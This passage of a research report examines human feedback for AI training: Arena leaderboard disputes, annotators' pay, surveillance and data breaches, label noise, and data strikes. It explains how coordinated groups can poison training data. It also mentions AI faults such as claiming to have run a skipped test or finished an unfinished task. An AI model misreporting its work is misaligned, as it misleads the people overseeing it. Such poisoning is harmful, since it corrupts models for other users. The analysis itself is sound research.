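The win rate more than doubled, a relative gain of 112%. Most of the gain came with the first 30%, and general knowledge did not improve. Volunteers' data made the model much better at the kinds of requests Arena's visitors make, which is more useful to a developer that wants a high rank than to one whose customers ask for other things.

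Arena objected that this experiment involved no human votes, since another AI model, GPT-4o, judged the answers. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's real rankings. But a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for one trained on the same kind of prompts. Such a model could learn to score well with the AI judge without pleasing people as much. Arena is therefore right that the 112% figure does not apply to its leaderboard. The experiment is still good evidence that the data has commercial value. It doesn't show how much of that value comes from the votes, because the models learned from example conversations rather than from a reward model.

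### Arena's reply on private testing

Singh and colleagues also argued that private testing inflates scores. A developer that tests many versions and publishes only the best is partly selecting for luck. For 50 equally good versions, the highest measured score should be about 2.25 standard deviations above the true score. If the standard deviation is about 5 points, the best version would appear about 11 points better than it is. With a quarter as many votes per version, both the standard deviation and the inflation would double.

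Arena's own estimate is also eleven points, for 50 versions with 3,000 votes. The company said the study's larger figure, more than 100 points, came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of noise. It added that the bonus shrinks after a model's release as new votes come in, which is correct if the noise is the only problem. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

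A developer can also use private tests to find the version that visitors like most, and new votes would not remove that advantage. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. But the best model on Arena may not be the best elsewhere. According to Surge AI, a company that sells annotation, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta tuned for the leaderboard answered a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address the main complaint, that companies could hide the scores of their weaker versions.

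Some of the dispute is about which models count as open. Arena said the study had credited open models with 8.8% of the data and that the correct figure was 40.9%. The study gives 8.9% for fully open-source models alone and another 29.7% for models whose weights anyone can download, such as Llama. The total, 38.6%, is close to Arena's figure. Arena also pointed out that it had published its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024. That policy mentioned anonymous tests, but after the study Arena agreed to state explicitly that a developer may test several versions.

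Neither side asked the voters what they thought. Singh and colleagues object that companies benefited most from the public's free feedback, but many visitors may have been content to get free answers in return.

### Whether people voted less after the company was formed

The number of votes has grown. Singh and colleagues assembled records of about 2 million comparisons, which run mostly to January 2025. By June 2026 the total had passed 10 million, according to Constantin. LMArena reported in *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* that its community had grown more than 25-fold in a year. By October 2026 the company claimed tens of millions of visits a month, according to 杨 (2026) in *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资*.

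Chatbot Arena is the clearest case so far of contributions rising while a business built on them grew, but it is weak evidence that contributors don't mind the commercial use. Visitors immediately get something very useful, and that benefit doesn't depend on trusting the company for years. Most current voters also arrived after Arena became a company, so they have no earlier arrangement to compare it with. The totals don't show whether the volunteers from 2023 and 2024 stayed, and no similar site remained a university project for comparison.

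There is also little evidence on the quality of votes. Surge AI examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Two people choosing at random between two answers would disagree half the time, so the votes matched the company's judgments no better than chance. Trained annotators in Ouyang and colleagues' experiment disagreed with one another about 27% of the time. Surge AI sells the expert judgments that would replace Arena's votes, and it used the figure to argue against the leaderboard. It also made no comparison over time, so its result can't show whether voters became less careful after 2025.

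Some votes may not be honest judgments. People can vote many times, or recognise a model from its style and vote for the company they favour. Arena's rankings now affect sales and investment, so people have more reason to do this than when the site was a research project.

Arena has also begun to rank models on alignment, meaning how well their behaviour fits what people want. 杨 lists three of the faults this ranking counts: taking actions nobody asked for, attributing statements to the wrong source, and claiming to have finished an unfinished task. These faults are harder to judge than style. A visitor who spends a minute on two answers can tell which reads better, but may not notice that a model skipped a test it reported running.

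## Paid annotators: changed conditions, exposed data and the quality of judgments

Developers pay annotators when they want more careful judgments than a visitor's quick vote. Payment removes part of the hold-up problem, because an annotator who has earned $50 for an hour of grading loses little if the developer later uses the grades for something else. But after annotators join, the firms that hired them can still cut their pay, cancel their projects or record their screens. Experiments suggest that such changes affect how long people stay, and perhaps how carefully they work.

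### The firms and the tasks

AI developers buy much of this work from intermediaries. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia use at least 30 of them. Some, like Appen, are outsourcing firms, and others are platforms where contractors take work by the project or task.

Scale AI runs one of the largest platforms, Outlier, which has more than 900,000 freelancers, according to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*. Surge AI worked with about a million annotators in 2025 and appears to own the platform DataAnnotation (*Surge AI*, Kris Yotam's wiki). Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, but this figure counts active people, so it isn't comparable with the other two figures. Turing, which started by finding remote jobs for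 software engineers, now also sells training data to AI developers.

Much of the work is still the kind that RLHF needs. DataAnnotation lists ranking responses, checking facts and reviewing AI-written text, and says applicants need no technical background. The better-paid work has moved to specialists. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) explains that models improved quickly at programming because a computer can test whether code runs. A financial analysis or an advertisement has no such test, so AI companies pay professionals to write detailed criteria for judging answers.

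For example, a lawyer might decide that a good answer to a question about eviction names the right statute (3 points), gives the notice period (2 points) and cites no invented cases (5 points). An AI model can then check each new answer against the list. An answer that misses only the notice period scores 8 out of 10, and the developer trains its model to score higher.

If the lawyer takes four hours to write the criteria at $100 an hour, they cost $400, whether the developer uses them to score ten answers or ten thousand. The criteria also stay useful for later models, unlike comparisons between a retired model's answers. A developer with a large collection of criteria therefore depends less on a steady supply of new judgments, at least until its models' answers meet all the criteria.

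Malone (2026) reported in November, in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, that specialists can earn $100 an hour or more. Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Outlier offers up to $50 an hour for work on AI agents, and says bonuses that resemble surge pricing add an average of 7.5% to contributors' earnings.

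Hourly rates are a poor guide to income, because few annotators have steady work. Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, according to AI Productivity. Divided among 30,000 people, that is about $350 a week each, or seven hours of work at $50 an hour. The payroll and headcount figures may not be from the same week, and some people earn far more than the average, but most evidently don't work there full-time.

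Many specialists also have few alternatives, so they may stay even if they expect bad treatment. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates who can't find jobs. Some lost work to the technology they now help to train.

### Who owns the judgments

Annotators usually give up the copyright in their work, whereas photographers on Unsplash and people who answered questions on Stack Overflow kept theirs. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* transfers all rights in the work to the customer, "without the right to any compensation" for the transfer. Mercor requires contractors to sign an agreement assigning their inventions. They can read it first, but Mercor won't remove or amend any clause.

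The platforms also reserve the right to change the conditions. Mercor's September 2025 *Terms of service* let the company change the terms at any time without prior notice and treated continued use as acceptance, though Mercor promised its best efforts to tell workers about important changes. The terms also barred workers from working for any client Mercor had introduced until two years after they left, unless Mercor agreed, which made it harder to leave the platform and keep the work.

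A customer with full ownership of a set of judgments can reuse it across models or sell it. The contract between the platform and the customer may restrict this, but the annotator has no say in that contract and normally doesn't see it. Annotators may not know who the customer is. Managers on one Mercor project referred to the customer only as "the client", and Outlier's *Community Guidelines* forbid contributors to disclose a customer's identity or discuss projects outside approved channels.

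A retroactive change in how judgments are used is therefore easy to make and hard for annotators to discover. That may be why their known complaints are about pay, cancelled work and personal data rather than later uses of their old judgments.

Former employers may have a stronger claim, because a banker who writes criteria for valuing a company may draw on methods or templates that belong to a bank. Workers can usually sell their general skills, but they can't sell a client's spreadsheet. Mercor says that professional know-how belongs to the individual and that it has strict rules to keep confidential material out.

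### Cancelled projects, lower pay and employment status

Katya (a pseudonym used by 凤凰网), a former journalist, had lost her marketing work to AI when Mercor offered her a writing job advertised at $45 an hour or more. She agreed to a background check and monitoring software, then joined several hundred people writing questions, ideal answers and criteria for judging them. The project stopped two days later, and within days a manager announced that it was cancelled. Katya had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. When Mercor offered her another project, with a briefing 45 minutes after she signed, she accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

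In a larger case, according to press reports in November 2025, Mercor ended a project for Meta that had employed about 5,000 contractors at $21 an hour and offered them similar work at $16. The second project was formally new, so Mercor had not changed anyone's existing rate, but the offer amounted to a 24% pay cut.

According to Eastern Eye, some Outlier contractors told reporters that their tasks had come to include collecting material from social media and handling sensitive content.

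Customers cause some of the instability. Appen's US workers on a Google project won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour in 2023, and a year later Google ended the contract, which had provided about 30% of Appen's revenue. Google said it wanted to be more efficient and would move the work to new suppliers. The timing doesn't prove that Google ended the contract because of the raise, but it gave other annotators reason to fear that a successful campaign could lead to job losses.

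Lawsuits have challenged the platforms for treating annotators as independent contractors, who normally get no minimum wage, overtime or sick pay. A law firm brought a class action against Scale in late 2024 and a similar one against Surge in May 2025. Dzieza reports in *Another AI data annotation company gets sued* that the second suit accuses Surge of tightly controlling how and when annotators work, and of not paying them for the extensive training and tests they must complete before a project.

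Unpaid training lowers an annotator's effective hourly pay more when a project is short. Suppose an annotator spends two unpaid hours learning the instructions for a task that pays $20 an hour. If the project provides eight hours of paid work, the effective rate is $16 an hour, but if it ends after two, the rate is $10. Annotators who expect a project to be cancelled therefore have good reason to skim the instructions.

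Scale told Silva that its contributors choose when and how much to work, and that it has safeguards to keep their earnings at or above the local minimum wage. The US Department of Labor dropped an investigation into the company's pay and use of contractors in May 2025. Fairwork, a research project that rates platforms, has assessed four of the 30 suppliers Silva identified and given each a score below 5 out of 10. Scale called parts of Fairwork's method too subjective. Appen said it had since introduced rates that guarantee at least the local minimum wage.

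### Monitoring and exposed data

On 27 October 2026 noyb filed five complaints against Scale in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, describes up to 19 trackers that record keystrokes, mouse movements and other data. Researchers found that the records could be used to replay a whole work session. Workers must also send identity documents and a video of their face to an outside company, and the complaints allege that Scale repeated these checks without explanation.

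Scale rejected the allegations. It said that it discloses its practices, that contributors agree to them, and that the checks prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and make payments accurate. It also said it does not sell contributors' personal data or train customers' models on it. As of early November, regulators had not found any wrongdoing.

Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, compared that reply with Outlier's documents. A notice dated 19 August 2026 says that monitored projects can capture the worker's screen about once a minute, including other tabs and private notifications, and that Scale may withhold payment over a single image in severe cases. Contributors can refuse, but then can't do paid work on those projects. The notice gives legitimate interest as the legal basis, as Meta did for its AI training, so the monitoring's lawfulness would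 not depend on workers' consent.

The notice covers only the screen-recording tool, which Scale says can't log keystrokes. The tracking complaint from noyb is about software on the website, so both descriptions could be accurate.

Collecting so much data also creates a risk that it will be exposed, which Mercor's contractors have faced. In March 2026 hackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to AI models. Mercor confirmed that it was affected, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). Bindley (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that at least seven class actions followed within weeks. The breach allegedly exposed recorded job interviews, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers.

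Besides objecting to the breach, the plaintiffs accuse Mercor of improperly collecting, monitoring and sharing their data, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). Mercor tells workers on its help page that their data is secure and that the company does not sell it.

Mercor's files may also have revealed how AI developers train their models. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that Meta suspended its work with Mercor while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated. Contractors on Meta projects were reportedly told they couldn't log hours during the pause, and on at least one project, managers said only that they were reassessing its scope (GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor*). Some of the people whose data may have been exposed could therefore also have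 lost income.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work. At the time, Scale was also supplying Meta's competitors. An annotation company sees the questions a developer wants answered and the standards the developer sets, which reveal what the next model is supposed to do better.

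Google quickly decided to leave Scale, reportedly to keep Meta from learning Google's strategy. It had accounted for about $150 million of Scale's revenue, or around 20%. OpenAI also stopped using Scale, but said it had begun winding down the work months earlier because it needed more specialised data. Its departure is therefore weaker evidence of lost trust than Google's.

Scale had the same kind of problem with its customers that platforms have with contributors. Google had already shared information that it could not take back, and a new owner gave Scale a possible reason to use that information differently. Google could leave without proof of misuse because the risk had risen and other suppliers were available. Silva points out that large technology companies keep contracts with several annotation firms, partly to avoid depending on any one of them. Reddit's users had no comparable alternative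 and mostly stayed.

A month after the deal, Scale cut 14% of its workforce (200 employees and 500 contractors). It told Silva that it remained independent and that no evidence linked Meta's investment to contributors' earnings or opportunities. Outsiders would struggle to show such a link because Scale doesn't publish how much work each customer provides. But losing a customer that size must have reduced the work available unless other customers replaced it.

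The break may not have been complete. noyb's October 2026 announcement still lists Google and OpenAI among Scale's best-known customers, although the press articles it cites may be out of date.

### Experiments on pay, fairness and care

Higher pay alone does little to improve quality. Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, varied the pay for simple tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Better-paid workers did more tasks, but not more accurately. They also thought their work was worth more, so they did not feel more generously paid. The payment method mattered more, as people worked better when paid for completing a quota than when paid for each item.

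Low pay doesn't drive many people away either. Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, estimated that a customer on Mechanical Turk who offers 10% less pay gets only about 1% less labour.

Workers react much more strongly to a cut in a rate they have already been earning. Chen and Horton (2016), in *Are Online Labor Markets Spot Markets for Tasks?*, hired people on Mechanical Turk and then proposed lower pay for further work. Many quit, though fewer did when given a reason that seemed fair, and there was some evidence that people given an unreasonable explanation did worse work afterwards. When the researchers lowered the pay without asking workers whether they wanted to continue, the quitting disappeared, with no apparent loss of quality.

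The last result resembles the effect of an opt-out. Workers can more easily overlook a pay cut, or at least tolerate it, when they don't have to accept or reject it. A platform that measures only resignations would therefore conclude that its workers don't mind.

In *Do Wage Cuts Damage Work Morale?*, Kube, Maréchal and Puppe (2013) found a larger response in ordinary employment. They hired students to catalogue library books after leading them to expect €15 an hour. When students learned on arrival that they would get €10, they catalogued over 20% fewer books, while a surprise raise to €20 had no effect. This suggests that falling short of workers' expectations reduces output more than exceeding them increases it.

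*Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (Chandler and Kapelner, 2013) comes closest to testing how the use of data affects the people who label it. About 2,500 workers on Mechanical Turk marked objects in medical images, all for the same pay. Those told they were helping researchers find tumour cells labelled more images than a comparison group, with no significant change in quality. Those told their labels would be discarded labelled as many images as the comparison group, but less accurately. However, the workers learned the purpose before they started, so the study doesn't show how people react to a new use of work they have already done.

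### Annotators who use AI

If an annotator pastes a task into a chatbot, a developer that paid for human judgment gets a model's output instead. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) tried to measure this in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to shorten summaries of medical research, recorded their keystrokes to see who pasted text, and trained a classifier to recognise AI writing. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used AI. The sample was only 46 summaries, so the range represents 15 to 21 of them, and chance alone could move either figure by about 14 percentage points. Summarising is also one of the easiest tasks to give a chatbot.

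In a larger follow-up, the same group and colleagues put the rate at about 30% when workers got no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to copy and paste cut the rate by about half. The AI-assisted summaries were good but very similar, and summaries from people asked to avoid AI contained less of the essential information. A company that checks only whether each answer is good would therefore tend to reward the people who broke the rule.

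Later evidence comes mostly from surveys. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found that 34% of people on a research platform admitted using AI to answer open-ended questions. Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that filled in questionnaires by itself and passed 99.8% of the attention checks researchers use to catch careless respondents, so these checks evidently no longer work against software.

There appears to be no public estimate of how many specialists on Outlier, Mercor or Surge's platforms use AI when they shouldn't. The 2023 figure should not be used as a substitute, because conditions have changed. Models are far better now, which makes using them more tempting, but platforms also monitor annotators' screens and pay some people by the hour, which may discourage it. Outlier bans outside tools unless a project requires them, so an annotator who uses AI to check a calculation may be breaking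 the same rule as one who copies a whole answer.

Fake identities add to the problem. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for platforms such as Outlier. As a result, the person doing the work may not be the one who passed the qualification test. This gives Scale good reason to check faces and documents, whatever regulators decide about its methods.

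Inc. magazine reported in June 2025 that Scale had struggled with spam on a Google project in 2023 and 2024. According to the internal documents it described, some contributors had submitted nonsense or text from ChatGPT. Scale disputed the report and said its safeguards removed such work before it reached customers.

### Distrust, piece rates and weak checking

Resentful workers may take less care, but piece rates also reward speed, and weak checking lets bad work through. A simple model separates the three. An annotator gains from taking a shortcut when

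s > p × (w + F) + g

Here, s is the value of the time saved, p the chance of getting caught, w the pay for the task, F the value of future work on the platform, and g the annotator's own reluctance to cheat. Piece rates raise s, because someone who finishes sooner can start another paid task. Weak checking lowers p, and distrust lowers g.

Suppose a task pays $20 and the shortcut saves time worth $10. Someone with no scruples (g = 0) who expects $180 of further work gains by cheating only if the chance of getting caught is below 5%, since 10/(20 + 180) = 0.05. If a series of cancelled projects leads the same person to expect only $20 of further work, the threshold rises to 25%. The platform would then need to catch cheating five times as often to keep this person honest, even if the cancellations caused no resentment.

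Hourly pay reduces the reward for rushing but gives annotators a reason to claim hours they didn't work, so platforms monitor them. Monitoring raises p but may lower g if annotators find it insulting. Which effect is larger probably depends on the task. A screen recording can reveal that someone copied from a chatbot, but not whether a lawyer thought hard before choosing the better of two answers.

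Honest annotators can also produce poor labels. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the US union CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, covers inadequate training, time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics. An annotator who misunderstands the instructions will make the same mistake whether or not they trust the company.

There is more direct evidence that piece rates and weak checking affect the quality of judgments than that distrust does. Mason and Watts changed the payment scheme and found that quality changed, and Veselovsky and colleagues reduced AI use by making AI harder to use. The best evidence for distrust is Chen and Horton's finding about unreasonable explanations, but it is tentative and concerns pay.

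No published study appears to link a retroactive change in how data is used to worse annotation. The link is an inference from experiments on pay cuts and on the purpose of work, and from the behaviour of unpaid contributors such as Unsplash's photographers. Authors who want a say over licensing show that people care how their work is used, but this doesn't establish that paid graders become less careful when they have no say.

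Researchers could test the link by paying annotators by the hour to compare AI answers, including some pairs where experts agree which answer is better. Halfway through, they would tell a random third of the annotators that another company will also train on the comparisons already made. They would tell another third about a new use they would probably welcome, such as medical research, and tell the rest nothing. If errors rose only in the first group, the unwelcome use would be the likely cause, because pay and checking would be the same for everyone. The researchers would also have to track who quit, since the people who minded most might leave before making any mistakes.

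## What missing or distorted feedback does to a trained model and its oversight

When contributors lose trust, some may label carelessly and others may leave. Careless labeling mostly adds random error, which a developer can overcome by collecting more labels. But if the people who leave hold different views from those who stay, collecting more labels from those who stay won't help, and the trained model may learn the opposite of what the original group preferred.

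Developers can replace many human ratings with AI judges, automatic checks and small panels of experts. This protects much of their work if many contributors leave, but it makes them more dependent on a few specialists. They still need large numbers of ordinary people to answer questions about contested values and to find rare faults.

### Random errors and the cost of extra labels

Suppose a share P of annotators would prefer answer A to answer B if they all judged carefully, and each label has a chance e of recording the wrong choice. A label favours A if the annotator prefers A and the label is right, or prefers B and the label is wrong. The recorded share for A is therefore

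P(1 − e) + (1 − P)e = e + (1 − 2e)P

If 90% of people prefer A and a random 20% of labels are wrong, 74% of the recorded labels favor A, so A still wins. With enough labels, A wins at any error rate below 50%, because random errors move the result toward an even split but never past it.

The errors multiply A's lead over an even split by 1 − 2e. The uncertainty of an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so a developer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons to detect the smaller lead equally reliably.

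| Share of labels that are wrong (e) | Recorded share for A if 90% prefer it | Comparisons needed, relative to no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 82% | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 74% | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 66% | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 58% | 25 |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the error rate, e, for most real annotation between 5% and 20%. The 27% disagreement among Ouyang and colleagues' annotators is consistent with that range. If every pair had one right answer and all disagreement came from independent mistakes, e would be about 16%. The real error rate was probably lower, because some annotators will have preferred a different answer.

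A developer who knows e can correct for it. The guide describes a version of direct preference optimisation that subtracts the expected contribution of the wrong labels and divides the result by 1 − 2e. This removes the bias but doesn't recover the lost information, so the developer still needs the extra comparisons. When e = 0.5, the divisor is zero and the labels carry no information.

### Reward models trained on noisy labels

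Experiments mostly confirm that reward models tolerate a fair amount of random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some training labels with random ones and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a model picks the better answer. Accuracy was 84.3% with clean labels, 80.4% when a quarter were random and 75.7% when half were. With only random labels it was 53.2%, close to guessing. A random label is right about half the time, so replacing half the labels makes roughly a quarter of them wrong.

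However, accuracy can hide much of the damage. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on a public set of human preferences with up to half of the labels reversed. With 10% reversed, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers, shrank much faster. The smaller model's margin halved with 16.3% of labels reversed, and the larger model's halved with 32.6%.

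The formula above helps explain this. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, and random errors rarely change that. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds, which is 2.2 when 90% prefer A. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the recorded share falls to 74% and the gap roughly halves to 1.05, but A still scores higher.

The size of the gap matters when the developer trains a language model against the reward model. Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling τ, the penalty for moving away from the starting point, so the language model learns less from the feedback. A developer can scale the rewards back up, but this also magnifies the reward model's mistakes.

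Wu tested the practical effect by generating 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and using each reward model to choose the best. The model trained with half the labels reversed chose answers that were no better than random picks. Yet the scores it gave them kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen apparent progress. Wu judged quality with the reward model trained on unaltered labels, not with people, so the test doesn't show how much worse users would have found the answers.

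Which labels are wrong also matters. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the clearest preferences, the reward signal stayed largely intact, but reversing the 30% with the closest calls nearly destroyed it. Tired or resentful annotators would probably make most of their mistakes on close calls, which take the most effort. But annotators who guess still get about half of the close calls right, whereas Wu reversed every one, so the experiment is closer to a worst case than to ordinary carelessness.

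The effect of wrong labels also varies with the training method. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), direct preference optimisation was among the methods that lost accuracy fastest as the share of reversed labels rose. *PaTaRM* (2025) reports that a standard reward model got steadily worse as the share of wrong labels rose, while a design that scores answers against written criteria reached a slightly higher peak with 10% to 20% of labels wrong than with none. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise altered 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The trend found with clean labels persisted, though less neatly, and the researchers suspect that averaging out the noise would take more comparisons.

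### How departures can reverse a preference

Suppose 100 annotators choose between two model behaviors, X and Y. If 60 of them prefer X with probability 0.9 and the other 40 prefer it with probability 0.2, average support for X is (60 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.2)/100, or 62%.

| Who leaves | Annotators left | Support for X |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 62% |
| 40% of each group | 60 | 62% |
| Half of the group that favours X | 70 | 50% |
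| Two thirds of the group that favours X | 60 | 43% |

Forty people leave in both the second and last rows, but the majority changes only in the last. Asking the remaining 60 people for ten times as many judgments would only make the developer more confident in the 43% figure.

The usual quality checks may not detect the problem. If everyone in the group that favours X left, two randomly chosen annotators from those remaining would agree 68% of the time, up from 53% before. A company that treats agreement as a sign of quality would think its data had improved.

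A developer can sometimes correct for departures by weighting. In the last row, counting each remaining member of the depleted group three times brings support for X back to 62%, but the 60 people then give only about as much precision as 45 with equal weights. For weighting to work, the developer also has to know who belongs to which group, and the members who stayed must resemble those who left. That is doubtful when people leave over a loss of trust, because those who stay probably minded least.

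Departures often seem selective. On Unsplash, for instance, professionals cut their uploads more than amateurs did.

### Does it matter who gives the feedback?

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) compared models trained on feedback from different sets of people. Their full data set had 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 people. They selected 145 of these people as a panel that roughly matched US adults on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. The panel had supplied only 5,737 comparisons, a tenth of the total.

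They then asked each model 3,000 questions based on a 75-clause set of principles that about 1,000 US adults had written and voted on in an earlier project. An AI judge ranked the answers by how well they followed the principles. The model trained on the panel beat the model trained on everyone in 61.8% of comparisons.

This suggests that a small representative group can be more useful than a large unrepresentative one, but 61.8% probably overstates how much representation helped. The researchers also trained a model on everyone's feedback, weighting each person by their chance of selection for a panel, which they prove is equivalent on average to training on many such panels. The weighted model beat the unweighted one in only 52% of comparisons. Some of the single panel's larger advantage may have come from the particular people drawn, or from training repeatedly on a smaller data set. Also,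 only 56 of the 145 panel members were from the US sample.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) provides further evidence that it matters who gives the feedback. The researchers collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany and found that models trained on different social groups' preferences behaved differently. Majority voting discards minority views even when no contributors have left, and preserving raters' disagreement reduced toxic output about 53% more than majority voting did.

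Removing poor annotators can also change the result. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) filtered out the people who gave the most inconsistent answers, and the majority's verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent answers leaned in one direction, so they did not average out as random errors would. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that changes in annotators' state as they work could also cause systematic errors. A developer who drops inconsistent annotators therefore needs to check whether they differ from the rest in their views as well as in how careful they are.

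### Raters who misreport their preferences

Some contributors may stay and exaggerate their preferences to influence the model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that one such contributor can, in the worst case, make an existing training method produce almost arbitrarily bad results.

A simple average has the same weakness. Suppose five people's true ratings of a behaviour are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8, which average 4. If the last person reports 18, the average rises to 6, but the median stays at 3. The researchers propose a training method based on medians, which leaves people little to gain from exaggerating. But a strong preference then counts for less even when it is honest, since the median would also be 3 if the last person's true rating were 4 instead of 8.

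They also show that this kind of trade-off is unavoidable in general. If k people give feedback, any method that never rewards misreporting can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible average benefit. Their median method does better under extra assumptions, and its results improve as more people take part, so losing honest raters makes it harder to limit the influence of dishonest ones. These results are theoretical, apply to a simplified kind of reward model, and don't show how often real annotators misreport.

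### Data strikes

Contributors can also threaten to leave. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines data leverage as the power people have over technology companies that depend on their data. It describes three ways to use this power: withholding or deleting data (a data strike), supplying harmful data, and giving data to a competitor.

An earlier study, *Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019), simulated strikes against film recommendation systems and measured how much of the benefit of personalised recommendations was lost when 30% of users withheld their ratings.

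| | Smaller data set | Data set 20 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Users on strike | 1,800 | 41,400 |
| Benefit lost across all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Benefit lost by users not on strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

In the larger data set, most of the harm fell on the strikers, who no longer got personalised recommendations. Other users lost little because enough people with similar tastes remained. A strike had to include 77% of users to hurt the non-strikers as much as a 30% strike did in the smaller data set.

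For a strike against a language model, the 4.2% is the more relevant figure. Someone who refuses to let a chatbot train on their conversations usually gets the same answers as before, so the developer loses only the improvement their data would have made to the model's answers for everyone else. Strikers in the simulation could also remove their old ratings, which people can't do with a model that a company has already trained.

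Strikes were more effective within a speciality. When half the horror fans in the smaller data set withheld their ratings, recommendations worsened about seven times as much for the other horror fans as for everyone else. In *A short guide to data strikes* (2026), Vincent argues that growing training sets have made mass strikes harder, but that people still have leverage where few others share their knowledge. They can withhold their judgments of a model as well as their training data. In a narrow field, a developer may have only ten experts who can tell whether its model is any good.

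Paid annotators have less leverage when many others can do the same task. *Contesting Algorithmic Systems*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, notes that workers on platforms such as ride-hailing apps have little or no leverage when there are more of them than the work requires. The same should be true of freelancers on general annotation platforms with hundreds of thousands of workers, but not of a specialist whom the developer can't replace.

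Giving data to a competitor can be more effective than withholding it, because a small company gains more from each new contribution than a large one loses. In some simulations in *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?* (Vincent and Hecht, 2021), a small competitor got 80% of the way to the larger company's best performance when 20% of users gave it their data. In early 2026, organizers of a boycott of OpenAI called QuitGPT claimed 1.5 million participants, and use of Claude appeared to surge. But people who switched and then opted out of training, which Vincent recommends doing by default, became the competitor's customers without giving it their data.

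### What a small coordinated group can do

A group that coordinates changes to its data can influence a model with far fewer people than a strike would need, though only in a narrow way. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies groups whose members all give their data the same unusual feature and the same label. The group succeeds if the trained model links the feature to that label.

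If the model fits its training data as well as possible, the share of contributors needed for a success rate S is at most

α = Δξ / (1 − S + Δξ)

Here, ξ is how common the feature is in everyone else's data, and Δ, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how strongly that data links the feature to a different label. In the worst case (Δ = 1), a group aiming for 90% success needs at most half of all contributors if the feature appears in 10% of other people's data. If it appears in 0.1%, about 1% of contributors are enough.

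The researchers tested the theory on almost 30,000 CVs from a freelancing platform, training a language model to label each CV with the person's skills. Groups that could change both their CVs and the labels succeeded almost perfectly by altering fewer than 100 CVs, about a third of a percent. Groups that could change only their CVs needed to alter a few hundred. Hardt and colleagues corrected part of their analysis in 2024, but the correction concerns models that fit the data imperfectly, so it doesn't affect the formula above.

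These results depend on the feature being rare, on members following the same plan and on the company training on the data as it arrives. *Sync or Sink* (2025) finds that members' mistakes weaken a group's influence, so organisers may do better with a small, disciplined group than with a large one. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) reports that a second group acting at the same time can cut the first group's effect by up to 75%. Vincent and colleagues point out that if the company detects and removes the altered data, the action becomes an ordinary data strike.

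*Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that success in this theory concerns the model's predictions, not outcomes such as higher pay. A group might teach a model to react to one rare feature without making it worse overall or winning any concession from the company. Deliberately corrupting data can also harm other users and may be illegal. The more practical lesson for developers is that even an almost entirely honest data set can contain enough coordinated data to affect how a model handles rare cases.

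### Replacing human raters

Developers can reply that they no longer need so many people. They have four main substitutes, each of which works well for some tasks.

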